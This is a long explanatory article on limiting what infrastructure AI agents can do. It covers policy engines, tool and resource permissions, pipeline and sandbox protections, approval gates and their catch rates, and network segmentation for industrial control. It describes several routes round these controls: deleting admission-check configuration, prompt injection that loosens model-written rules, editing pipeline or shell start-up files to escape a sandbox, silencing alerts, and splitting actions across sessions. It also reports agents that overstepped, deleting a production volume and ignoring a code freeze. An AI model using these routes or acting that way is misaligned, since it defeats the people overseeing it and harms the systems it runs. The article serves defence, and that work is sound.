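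Admission control does not apply to ordinary reads, so it won't stop an agent from reading stored passwords if its role mistakenly allows it. Kubernetes also deliberately exempts changes to the configuration of outside checks from those checks, because a faulty one could otherwise lock administrators out of repairing it. An agent whose role lets it delete that configuration can therefore remove the check and then make the forbidden change. Only role permissions can prevent this, so administrators have to withhold permission to delete the configuration from every role an agent can have.

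### Organisation-wide denies in AWS

A large company usually has many AWS accounts, perhaps one for each team and environment. AWS Organizations groups them under a single management account, from which administrators can attach service control policies to the others. These policies grant nothing. They set an upper limit on what anyone in an account can do:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{granted in the account}} \cap P_{\text{allowed by the organisation}}$$

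A deny at this level applies to an account's administrators and even its root user, the login with full access that comes with every account. It does not apply to certain roles that AWS services use internally. The company could deny the deletion of backup vaults to every role that agents use. If a team later gave its agent full administrator rights, the deny would still apply, and the team could not lift it without help from the management account. This separates the people who set the limits from those who grant permissions day to day.

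Service control policies do not apply to users and roles in the management account. That account controls the policies, so its administrators could remove a deny on it whenever they wanted, and a mistaken deny might leave nobody able to repair the organisation. But an agent with a role in that account is also exempt from every organisation-wide deny, and with enough permissions it could remove the denies from all the other accounts.

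AWS advises companies to keep ordinary work out of the management account. A company might still run an agent there to look for savings, for example, because that account receives the bills for all the accounts. The company can instead export the billing data to another account and run the agent there.

### Prompts compared with enforcement

Setting up a policy engine takes work, so a company might prefer to tell the agent in its prompt which tools it may use. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well this works using a registry of 507 tools, labelled by field, such as payments or analytics. Each of the 200 tasks was an attempt to get an agent from one field to use a tool from another. The attempts included direct requests, hints, claims of authority such as "I'm the CFO", and conversations that began with a harmless request.

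Each of three models saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time and faced the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it had no guidance. In the second, its prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy between the model and the tools removed the forbidden ones from view and checked each call again. The figures show how often a model selected a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Prompt | Proxy |
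|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt that nearly solved the problem for Llama hardly helped with Qwen. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku. In tasks with such claims, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the prompt.

These rates probably overstate the danger in normal use, because the models had to choose a tool. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and made 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain it, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Those requests were not the adversarial tasks of the main test, but they suggest that much of Haiku's 11.5% rate came from the forced choice. Uppala tried only one prompt, and all three models are small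 by 2026 standards. The failures still support the main conclusion, since an operator cannot tell beforehand how well a given model will follow the prompt.

The zeros in the last column follow from the proxy's design rather than measuring how the models behave. As long as the proxy works, the result would be zero for any model and any set of tasks. The proxy hides every tool that the policy file withholds from an agent, and the study counts a violation when the model selects one of those tools. The model cannot select a hidden tool, and if it makes up a forbidden tool's name, the second check rejects the call.

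For the same reason, the zeros do not show that the policy file was right. If somebody had mistakenly given analytics agents the refund tool, that tool would not be in $U$, and the rate would still be zero however many refunds those agents issued. The rate also excludes harm done with permitted tools, such as a payments agent refunding the wrong customer. Uppala lists other attacks that the proxy cannot stop, including a stolen key for signing identity tokens and an agent that delegates to another with broader permissions.

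The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request on a single test machine and refused no permitted call in 140 harmless tasks. With the proxy instead of the prompt, Llama's success rate on those tasks rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, but Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in the list of tools given to the model.

### Rules about where information came from

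The proxy's rules depend only on the agent and the tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes SEAgent, a system whose rules also depend on what the agent has read. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which everyone is bound by central rules and users cannot grant exceptions at will. It labels every tool by what the tool acts on, how sensitive the action is and whether the output can be trusted. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tool outputs reached which later calls. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive change if unfiltered outside material appears earlier on the path to it, which is close to Biba's low-water mark policy.

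On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in realistic office, banking and travel tasks, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. When SEAgent protected the agent with four rules, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, where up to 80% of attacks in a category had worked on the unprotected agent.

Ji and colleagues tested how much SEAgent interferes with legitimate work using API-Bank, a set of 214 harmless tasks. The share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which they consider modest. But it fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that needed two tools, while it rose at least slightly on other tasks. The rules may not be the main reason for the drop. In a version of the test without the component that manages the agent's memory, SEAgent wrongly blocked no two-tool tasks, and correctness on those tasks fell by only eight percentage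 points. A company that adopted the rules alone might therefore see a smaller drop.

In that version, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks. Both times the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let hostile text reach sensitive tools.

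SEAgent differs from Cedar in two ways that matter for a no-write zone: it allows any action that no rule matches, and it applies the most specific matching rule first, so a narrow exception overrides a general refusal. When a rule requires the user's decision, the user can permanently allow that pattern, which adds such an exception. The tests also assume that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to, so the zeros don't measure how well SEAgent stops an agent that deletes a volume on its own initiative.

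### Permissions over tools and over resources

Policy engines enforce the rules they are given, so the rules themselves have to be right. The people who write the rules must decide, for example, whether a rule should name tools or the things those tools act on.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. With a common type of access token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A rule based on tools could block the other 38 or so, but the remaining two could still read from the user's private repositories. Only a rule that names the repository would prevent that.

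Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, build permissions from resources. An application arranges its resources in a tree, for example years, months and days in a calendar, or folders and files on a disk. A permission pairs one part of the tree with an action, such as reading October 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application reports which resources the call needs, and AC4A subtracts what the agent's permissions cover:

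$$\text{Remaining} = \text{Need} \setminus \text{Have}$$

AC4A allows a call only if the agent has every permission the call requires. If an agent needs to change three folders but has permission for only one, AC4A refuses the call.

Each application supplies its own subtraction function, and the details are easy to get wrong. The function must never leave out a resource that the agent needs and has no permission for. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need, but a function that always returned an empty set would meet that condition and allow everything. The application must also report correctly what each call will touch. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These examples can show that the method works on real applications, but not how many attacks it would stop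 or how many tasks it would block.

A script that reads a log file on a server usually has the same permissions as one that deletes it, as Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) explains. AWS's Trusted Remote Execution therefore checks a Cedar rule before each file, network or process operation. If a script that an agent has just written tries an operation the rules don't allow, it gets an error.

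Lower-level checks are harder to avoid but reveal less about what an action means. A rule about files can stop an agent from editing the backup configuration, but it cannot easily allow a longer backup schedule while refusing a shorter one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the extreme case of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks would be nearly meaningless, so one research system checks the web requests that the clicks produce. For infrastructure, it is probably most useful to check the cloud provider's own operations, because they specify both the action and the resource.

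### Rules that a model writes

The permissions an agent needs change from task to task, and few companies have the staff to write rules for each task. Several systems have a language model write the rules. *Progent* (2025) offers a language for rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on their inputs, and a model can draft these rules from the user's request. After a tool call, the model also checks whether the rules should change based on the result.

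*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that, in that second step, hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the restrictions meant to guard against it. The paper adds that handwritten rules are also error-prone. Parkinson and colleagues describe Progent as narrowing an agent's permissions automatically and widening them only with approval, which limits the danger if the person approving the change understands it.

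In AWS's AgentCore, an administrator describes a rule in ordinary English and a model translates it into Cedar. A program then turns the rule into a logical formula and checks it for faults, such as a permit that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The program also compares versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200. The program reports that the new version is more permissive, despite the extra condition. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, now gets the discount.

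A schema check is meant to catch errors like one in Ji and colleagues' paper, where the first rule tests an attribute called "integrality" but the labels define one called "integrity". This is presumably a misprint, but in a working deny rule it could disable the protection, depending on the engine.

Logical checks cannot establish whether a rule meets the company's needs. The rule "Agents may write to anything tagged 'application'" contains no contradictions, even if somebody has put that tag on the payroll database. AWS Greenlight, which entered preview in December 2026, supplements logical checks with human review. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of tool calls, and automated reasoning checks them for conflicts and for routes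 to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before approving a proposed rule, people can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

Replaying old calls is a good way to find rules that are too strict, because it shows which calls they block. It is less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because the dangerous call may not have happened yet. Greenlight can also propose updates from an agent's recent activity. If that activity includes something the agent shouldn't have done, a reviewer has to notice it.

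### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

An agent can safely restart one of three servers that share a website's work, but restarting all three at once takes the site offline. Cedar cannot allow single restarts while forbidding this combination, because it evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026). AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now treats Dogwood as the language for AgentCore, and existing Cedar rules remain valid in it.

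A Dogwood rule can count actions, add up amounts or require one event to come before another. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. Strands Box keeps one history of the agent's commands, code and tool calls, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whichever program read it. That history doesn't include reads of files that the owner grants to the agent directly, so those reads don't trigger the rule.

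In AgentCore the history covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so three agents in three sessions could each restart one server without exceeding a limit of one. A rule that requires an earlier approval still works in a new session, because the engine finds no approval in the empty history and refuses the request. But a rule that forbids an action after an earlier event fails, because the new history doesn't include that event. Companies should require an earlier approval where they can, and the program that starts the agent, not the agent, should choose the identifier.

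AgentCore allows at most 25 such rules per engine, and each can look back no more than 24 hours. The gateway and its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region. Because of the 24-hour limit, an agent that did something slightly harmful each day for a month would not trigger any of these rules.

### Elastic least privilege

Fixed rules must either give an agent enough permissions for every task or block many tasks. Parkinson and colleagues proposed a compromise in October 2026. An agent starts with a few permissions and can temporarily get more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each temporary permission uses part of a budget that refills slowly. Whatever its budget, the agent may never have certain combinations of access. The main one is access in a single session to untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them out.

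The cost per minute of the borrowed permissions is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi} \sum_{g} h_g \, w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$ (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), $h_g$ rises when the agent makes many requests, and $\phi$ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present. Suppose the agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so $\phi$ is 1/3. Reading a public repository's code then costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Writing to it as well would bring in the second element of the combination, and the cost rises to $3 \times (1+3) = 12$. The agent sees these prices when it plans. In the worked example, one that reads first and borrows write access for only six minutes spends 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

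In a second example, a bug report contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling blocks the request to publish the code. Both examples come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its parameters for illustration and warn against reading it as an empirical result. It is unknown whether real models would take the prices into account. They cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents each chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

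The ceiling would be awkward for infrastructure work. An agent that reads logs containing customers' text, consults a confidential configuration and restarts a server has all three forbidden elements. It would need an exception from the owner or a way to pass cleaned-up information to a separate session. The ceiling also depends on correct labels, as the forbid rule for roots of trust depends on correct tags.

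The budget limits how much extra power an agent has and for how long, but not how much harm it can do in that time. The proposal lets an agent keep write access for up to 20 minutes, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either putting irreversible actions in the ceiling or requiring a person to approve each use.

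## Agents that propose changes and people who apply them

An agent that carries out its own irreversible actions needs a production credential, even if a person has to approve those actions first. Software companies have long used a safer arrangement for their own programmers, in which one person drafts a change, another accepts it, and a separate program with the production credential applies it. An agent can draft changes this way without ever having that credential.

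### One change from ticket to deployment

Suppose an online shop's checkout service keeps running out of memory, and an engineer files a ticket. The shop keeps its infrastructure configuration as text files in a code repository, so the fix is to change a number in one file. The repository's main branch holds the files that describe the live system. Anyone who wants to change them edits a separate copy, called a branch, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into main. Whenever files change, a program called a pipeline runs fixed steps to test and deploy the result.

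| Step | What happens | Who can write, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ticket | An engineer describes the fault | Engineer: the ticket |
| 2. Diagnosis | The agent reads the ticket, logs and configuration | Nobody |
| 3. Draft | The agent edits the number and opens a pull request | Agent: its own branch |
| 4. Test and plan | The pipeline tests the edit and lists what it would change in production | Test job: a temporary test environment |
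| 5. Review | A second engineer reads the list and merges the edit | Reviewer: the main branch |
| 6. Deployment | The pipeline applies the listed changes | Deployment job: production |
| 7. Check | The agent reads the new memory figures | Nobody |

Only the deployment job can write to production. If the agent edits the wrong service, the mistake reaches production only if the reviewer misses it.

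The reviewer needs the list from step 4 as well as the edited line, because a small edit can have a large effect. Renaming a database in a configuration file, for example, can make some deployment tools delete it and create an empty one. The approval must cover only what the reviewer saw. If the agent adds an edit after step 5, the repository should cancel the approval. The deployment job should apply the saved list rather than work out a new one.

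### Why pipelines and agent settings need protection

The deployment job runs commands from a definition file, which is usually in the same repository as the configuration. Anyone who can edit that file and get the pipeline to run it can use the production credential for anything. One added line could delete a database or send the credential to an outside server. If an agent $a$ controls what a pipeline $p$ runs, then the agent can reach everything that the pipeline can:

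$$R(a) \supseteq R(p)$$

A pipeline also runs test scripts, build scripts and downloaded packages, which a coding agent often has good reason to edit, so protecting the definition file is not enough. Any job that runs unreviewed code needs a credential that cannot write to production. In the checkout example, the test job can only read production's current state, and the deployment job runs only files from the main branch. The test job's credential should not give access to secrets either, since a script on the agent's branch could print them.

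An agent that can comment on pull requests may also be able to deploy changes it drafted. Atlantis, a tool that applies infrastructure changes, does so when someone writes `atlantis apply` in a pull request comment, and it does not require an approval first unless the company has configured it to.

Like a policy engine's rules, an agent's own settings belong in the no-write zone, because they include the list of commands the agent may run without approval. Shell start-up files and Git's `.git` folder belong there too, because an agent in a sandbox could add commands to them that would later run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Commands in a start-up file run whenever the user opens a terminal, and Git, which tracks versions of code, can run scripts from the `.git` folder when the user saves a change.

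### What coding agents may not change

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers, which enforce much of the split between proposing and applying changes. According to GitHub, the agent can push edits to only one branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either, because otherwise one engineer with an agent could satisfy a rule that requires two people. The agent never receives comments from users without write access to the repository, so fewer strangers can plant instructions for it.

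By default, pipelines do not run on the agent's edits until a person with write access has reviewed them and approved the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets repository administrators skip this step so that tests start immediately. GitHub warns that pipelines may have access to tokens and secrets. The setting is reasonable if the pipelines that run on unmerged branches have no production credentials. Otherwise, it gives the agent production access before anybody has read its code.

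OpenAI's Codex can run on a programmer's machine, where the operating system confines it to a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex can edit files only in the current project and has no network access, and that it needs approval to go beyond either limit. Inside the project, the `.git` folder is read-only. The `.codex` and `.agents` folders are too, but only if they already exist, so a cautious company might create them in every project.

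In the cloud version of Codex, a setup script can use secrets while it installs the software a task needs, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. The agent then has no credential to find, the protection PocketOS lacked.

Users can switch off the local sandbox unless their employer prevents it. In describing how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) gives an example of central settings that allow only the read-only and project-only modes and that users cannot override.

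Anthropic's Claude Code has a longer list of protected files, including `.git`, shell start-up files and its own `.claude` settings folder. How well it protects them depends on the mode, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

- In *manual* mode, Claude Code asks the user before it writes to a protected file. The prompt for `.claude` includes an option to allow all such edits for the rest of the session.
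- In *auto* mode, a second model, the classifier, decides.
- *Don't ask* mode, meant for scripts, refuses the write.
- *Bypass permissions* mode allows it.

New sessions start in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and in manual mode on Enterprise plans. In auto mode, a model can approve exceptions for the protected files, so they are not strictly a no-write zone. Deny rules are firmer because they hold even in bypass mode, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. A limit that a user states in conversation, like the code freeze at SaaStr, is much weaker. The classifier rereads the conversation before each check, but the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

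The classifier's default rules also cover many indirect routes to production. They block Claude from deploying to production, granting cloud permissions, approving its own pull request, trying to disable a pipeline's checks, or posting comments such as `atlantis apply`.

Neither Codex nor Claude Code includes `.github/workflows`, the folder for GitHub's pipeline definitions, in its protected paths. Both agents can therefore edit these definitions as ordinary project files, although Claude Code's classifier should block a push that would send a secret to a new recipient. A company that wants to make these definitions a no-write zone has to do so in the repository, for example by requiring a named group to approve any change to the folder.

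### Access levels of operations agents

Operations agents investigate faults in running systems. A pull request may take too long during an outage, so some of these agents make changes directly. In one example in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, Azure SRE Agent drafts a fix, a manager approves it, and the agent carries it out. When the agent uses its own identity for this, its credential would work with or without approval, so only the product's software keeps it from acting before the manager approves.

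Azure SRE Agent has separate settings for permission level and run mode. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. A Reader agent can view resources, logs and measurements, and a Privileged agent can also change resources in the groups it manages. But Microsoft gives every agent, even a Reader, a role that can close alerts and update monitoring settings across a whole subscription, the unit in which Azure customers group and pay for resources. An agent that follows injected instructions could use this role to silence an alert that would have exposed the attack.

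The run mode determines whether the agent waits for approval. In Review mode, an administrator approves or denies each infrastructure change, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the general setting for a new agent is Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks, which start the agent automatically, default to Autonomous. In March 2026, Microsoft still documented Review as the default for response plans and the general setting as the upper limit on the agent's autonomy. By June, Microsoft had changed the default for response plans to Autonomous, and the general setting applied only when no more specific setting did. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers have to change the default to follow that advice.

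The default is less risky for a Reader agent because, even in Autonomous mode, it must ask an administrator for temporary permissions before making a change that its own identity doesn't allow. A Privileged agent with a default response plan can change production without anyone's approval.

In both modes, Microsoft also blocks the agent from running delete commands or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, and from modifying locked resources. The agent can run any other Azure command that its permissions allow. Microsoft's examples include creating a role assignment, which can give someone permission to change resources. A company should withhold the permission to create role assignments from the agent's identity, and administrators should be wary of letting the agent use theirs to create one.

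Review mode does not cover emails, chat messages or queries to outside systems, so an administrator has to write separate rules for these. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that only rules for the whole agent can forbid a tool.

AWS advises customers to grant AWS DevOps Agent only read-only permissions. For Kubernetes clusters, AWS says the agent's setup automatically creates a view-only policy. A newer feature, agent actions, lets the agent make changes, but only after the customer has registered a role for them and switched the feature on. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an independent test, found that every write needed an operator's approval. The agent repaired a network route but could not open a firewall port because AWS did not support that operation.

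The next table orders these levels and suggests when a company should move an agent between them.

| Level | What the agent may do | Move up when | Move down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read logs and settings, but no secrets | Engineers have checked its diagnoses against the causes they later confirmed | The agent exposes a secret |
| Proposal | Edit its own branch and open pull requests | Reviewers reject few proposals and catch errors planted as a test | It tries to change a pipeline or its own settings |
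| Approved change | Carry out one action after a person accepts it | One kind of action has a long clean record, and engineers have tested how to reverse it | An approved change causes harm, or reviewers start approving within seconds |
| Unattended change | Carry out listed, reversible actions | This is the highest level | It takes a harmful or unlisted action, a reversal fails, or the vendor replaces the model |

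Microsoft's advice on moving up is looser. It suggests observing the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous for the patterns "you're always approving". This is weak evidence in two ways. People who have stopped reading requests also approve all of them. And a few weeks may yield few cases. If engineers have carefully checked $n$ actions and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

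$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 20 harmless restarts, the rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about one in seven. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 restarts without harm. A company can accept less evidence for an action it can undo in seconds.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Two of these levels rely on a person to refuse bad changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would accept them, so these rates don't show that users are careless. Testing whether reviewers refuse bad changes requires requests known to be dangerous.

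Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

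| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. The testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. They mostly refused commands that the classifier also recognised easily.

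The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like reviewer fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, may have contributed. Measuring its effect would take a comparison group that saw the same commands from a human colleague.

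Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the alternative to manual review. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, so an administrator who sees a few requests a day for a familiar production system may well do much better. But the gap is so large that a company should not assume its reviewers catch most dangerous requests. It can check this by planting harmless test requests among the real ones.

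Many users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Codex has a similar option, in which a reviewer agent approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI notes that this changes who reviews a request without widening the agent's permissions.

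Neither automatic reviewer is an approval gate, because no named person accepts the action. Both are useful for routine commands that people would barely read. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

### Review load and the case for fewer gates

Suppose a company's agents make 200 requests a day, and checking each one properly takes two minutes:

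$$200 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 400 \text{ minutes} \approx 6.7 \text{ hours}$$

One engineer would spend nearly seven hours a day on approvals. At ten seconds per request, the same queue would take 33 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough time to find out which database an identifier refers to. If one request a day is dangerous and the reviewer catches 5% of such requests, as the testers did late in a session, the dangerous request gets through on about 19 days in 20.

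Security advice differs on how many actions need human approval. An opinion article published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, gives a long list that includes configuration changes, password resets, system modifications and large data transfers. Nearly everything an infrastructure agent writes is a configuration change or a system modification, so this list would put most of the 200 requests in the queue. AWS instead recommends human approval for irreversible actions. OpenAI similarly lets low-risk actions proceed internally and stops higher-risk ones for review.

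The shorter list is more convincing because it gives reviewers time to check. If six of the 200 requests are irreversible, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour. People also seem to engage more with larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is only suggestive, since a user may reject a plan out of taste rather than because it is dangerous.

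When few requests are gated, the company has to rely on narrow scopes, deny rules and soft deletion to limit the damage from the other 194. It also has to decide correctly which actions are irreversible. Deleting backups and sending data outside the company clearly are. Changing permissions is reversible in principle, but it should be treated as irreversible because an agent could use the new permission to do something irreversible before anyone withdraws it.

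A gate also works better if the reviewer can easily understand the request. At PocketOS, a reviewer who saw only `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier might have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belonged to staging. The request should state the resource's name, its environment, what depends on it, and whether a backup exists elsewhere. A program should get these facts from the provider, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging will describe the volume incorrectly.

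### Credentials for one approved action

An approval gate offers little protection if the agent already has a credential that works without approval. A just-in-time credential closes this gap because it does not exist until someone has approved the action:

1. The agent submits the exact operation and the resource it would affect.
2. A person accepts the request.
3. A separate service issues a token that permits this operation on this resource and expires within minutes.
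4. The agent or pipeline sends the request with the token, and the receiving server checks the token's scope.

AWS DevOps Agent uses a version of this, according to Classmethod's test. The role that the customer registers sets a ceiling, and each session gets only the part of it that covers the approved operations:

$$P_{\text{session}} = P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{approved}}$$

If an agent's role lets it change network routes and restart servers, but an operator approves only one route change, the agent cannot restart anything in that session.

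Azure SRE Agent can borrow an administrator's permissions, which usually cover far more than one repair needs. Safety therefore depends more heavily on the agent's software running only the approved command. Microsoft's ban on delete commands removes some of the risk.

If a reviewer mistakenly approves deleting the wrong volume, a credential bound to that one action will still permit the deletion. The service that issues these credentials also becomes part of the control plane, because it can grant access to anything in production. Agents must not be able to change its settings or answer its approval requests.

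## Network segmentation in industrial control systems

Most of the limits described so far depend on permissions. If an agent has a credential that is too broad, and no other rule forbids the action, its request succeeds. Network segmentation can still stop it. It divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so an agent that knows a server's administrator password cannot use it if its own machine has no route to that server. Let $P(a)$ be the systems that agent $a$'s credentials allow it to change, and $N(a)$ the systems that its machine can send traffic to. The systems it can change directly are then

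$$W(a) = P(a) \cap N(a).$$

A mistake that enlarges $P(a)$ does no direct harm as long as the extra systems stay outside $N(a)$.

Segmentation matters most in industrial control, where an incorrect write can injure people. Factories, waterworks and power stations run on operational technology (OT), programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The US standards institute's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2023) warns that many sensors, motors and the protocols they use lack authentication, so somebody on the network could forge their messages. Where nothing checks identity, $P(a)$ effectively includes everything, and the network is the main limit on what an agent can change.

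The FBI's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* reports that groups with modest skills got into industrial control devices through poorly secured remote-desktop connections that were open to the internet.

### Zones, gateways and one-way links

A zone is a group of systems with similar security needs. Traffic between zones passes through a gateway, a device or server that blocks any traffic the rules do not permit. A buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, often separates a plant from its company's offices. Office systems exchange data with servers in the DMZ and never connect to the plant itself.

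An outbound allow-list names the destinations that machines in a zone may contact, and the gateway blocks traffic to all others. Companies often have strict rules for incoming traffic but loose ones for outgoing traffic. NIST suggests making both equally strict.

The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued with partner agencies in 2026, recommends opening every connection from the OT side, so that the plant doesn't have to accept connections from outside. But a connection opened from inside usually carries data both ways. If a controller contacts a cloud service every minute to fetch instructions, all its connections are outbound, yet whoever runs the service controls the equipment.

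A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data flow in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a transmitter only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other. Because the hardware fixes the direction, nobody can restore two-way traffic by changing a setting. The NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow, so a diode that carries files into a plant will also carry infected ones. It also advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and coordinating them with software on the trusted side, since this recreates a two-way link.

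### From the sensors to the business network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels. The table applies it to a pump at a waterworks and adds the uses of AI that official guidance lists for each level.

| Level | Equipment | At the waterworks | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, pump motor | Source of data for models |
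| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that regulates the pump | Small trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance and billing systems | Agents and language models that support business processes |

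NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. A program on the business network at Level 4 then cannot contact the operator's screen, the controller or the motor directly.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies. The guidance places language models mainly on the business network, where they can work on data exported from the plant.

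CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system or an intermediary passes it on, so that the AI system has no lasting access to the plant. For transfers to business networks, it recommends one-way links and staging areas that people can audit. An attacker who takes over the AI system then gains no permanent route into the plant.

CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about physical safety, because they may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. CISA's guidance does not define a safety decision, so companies have to work out what counts as one, which is difficult. Ordering a spare bearing probably doesn't count and postponing the inspection of a pump that cools a chemical reactor probably does, but an agent might do both through the same maintenance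 form. A company should therefore decide in advance which kinds of equipment and work orders an agent may handle.

CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. It advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. But the guidance accepts small predictive models inside controllers. The NCSC is stricter about monitoring, analytics and business systems, which it says should observe OT equipment but have no direct control over it.

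Making people responsible helps only if they can act. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and asks for a way to return to manual control or conventional automation. Operators would need to practise this regularly.

### An agent that predicts pump failures

Suppose the waterworks wants an agent to warn it before a pump breaks down:

1. A sensor measures the pump's vibration, and the historian at Level 3 stores the readings.
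2. A one-way gateway copies the readings to a second historian in the DMZ.
3. The agent, on the business network, reads the second historian with a read-only credential.
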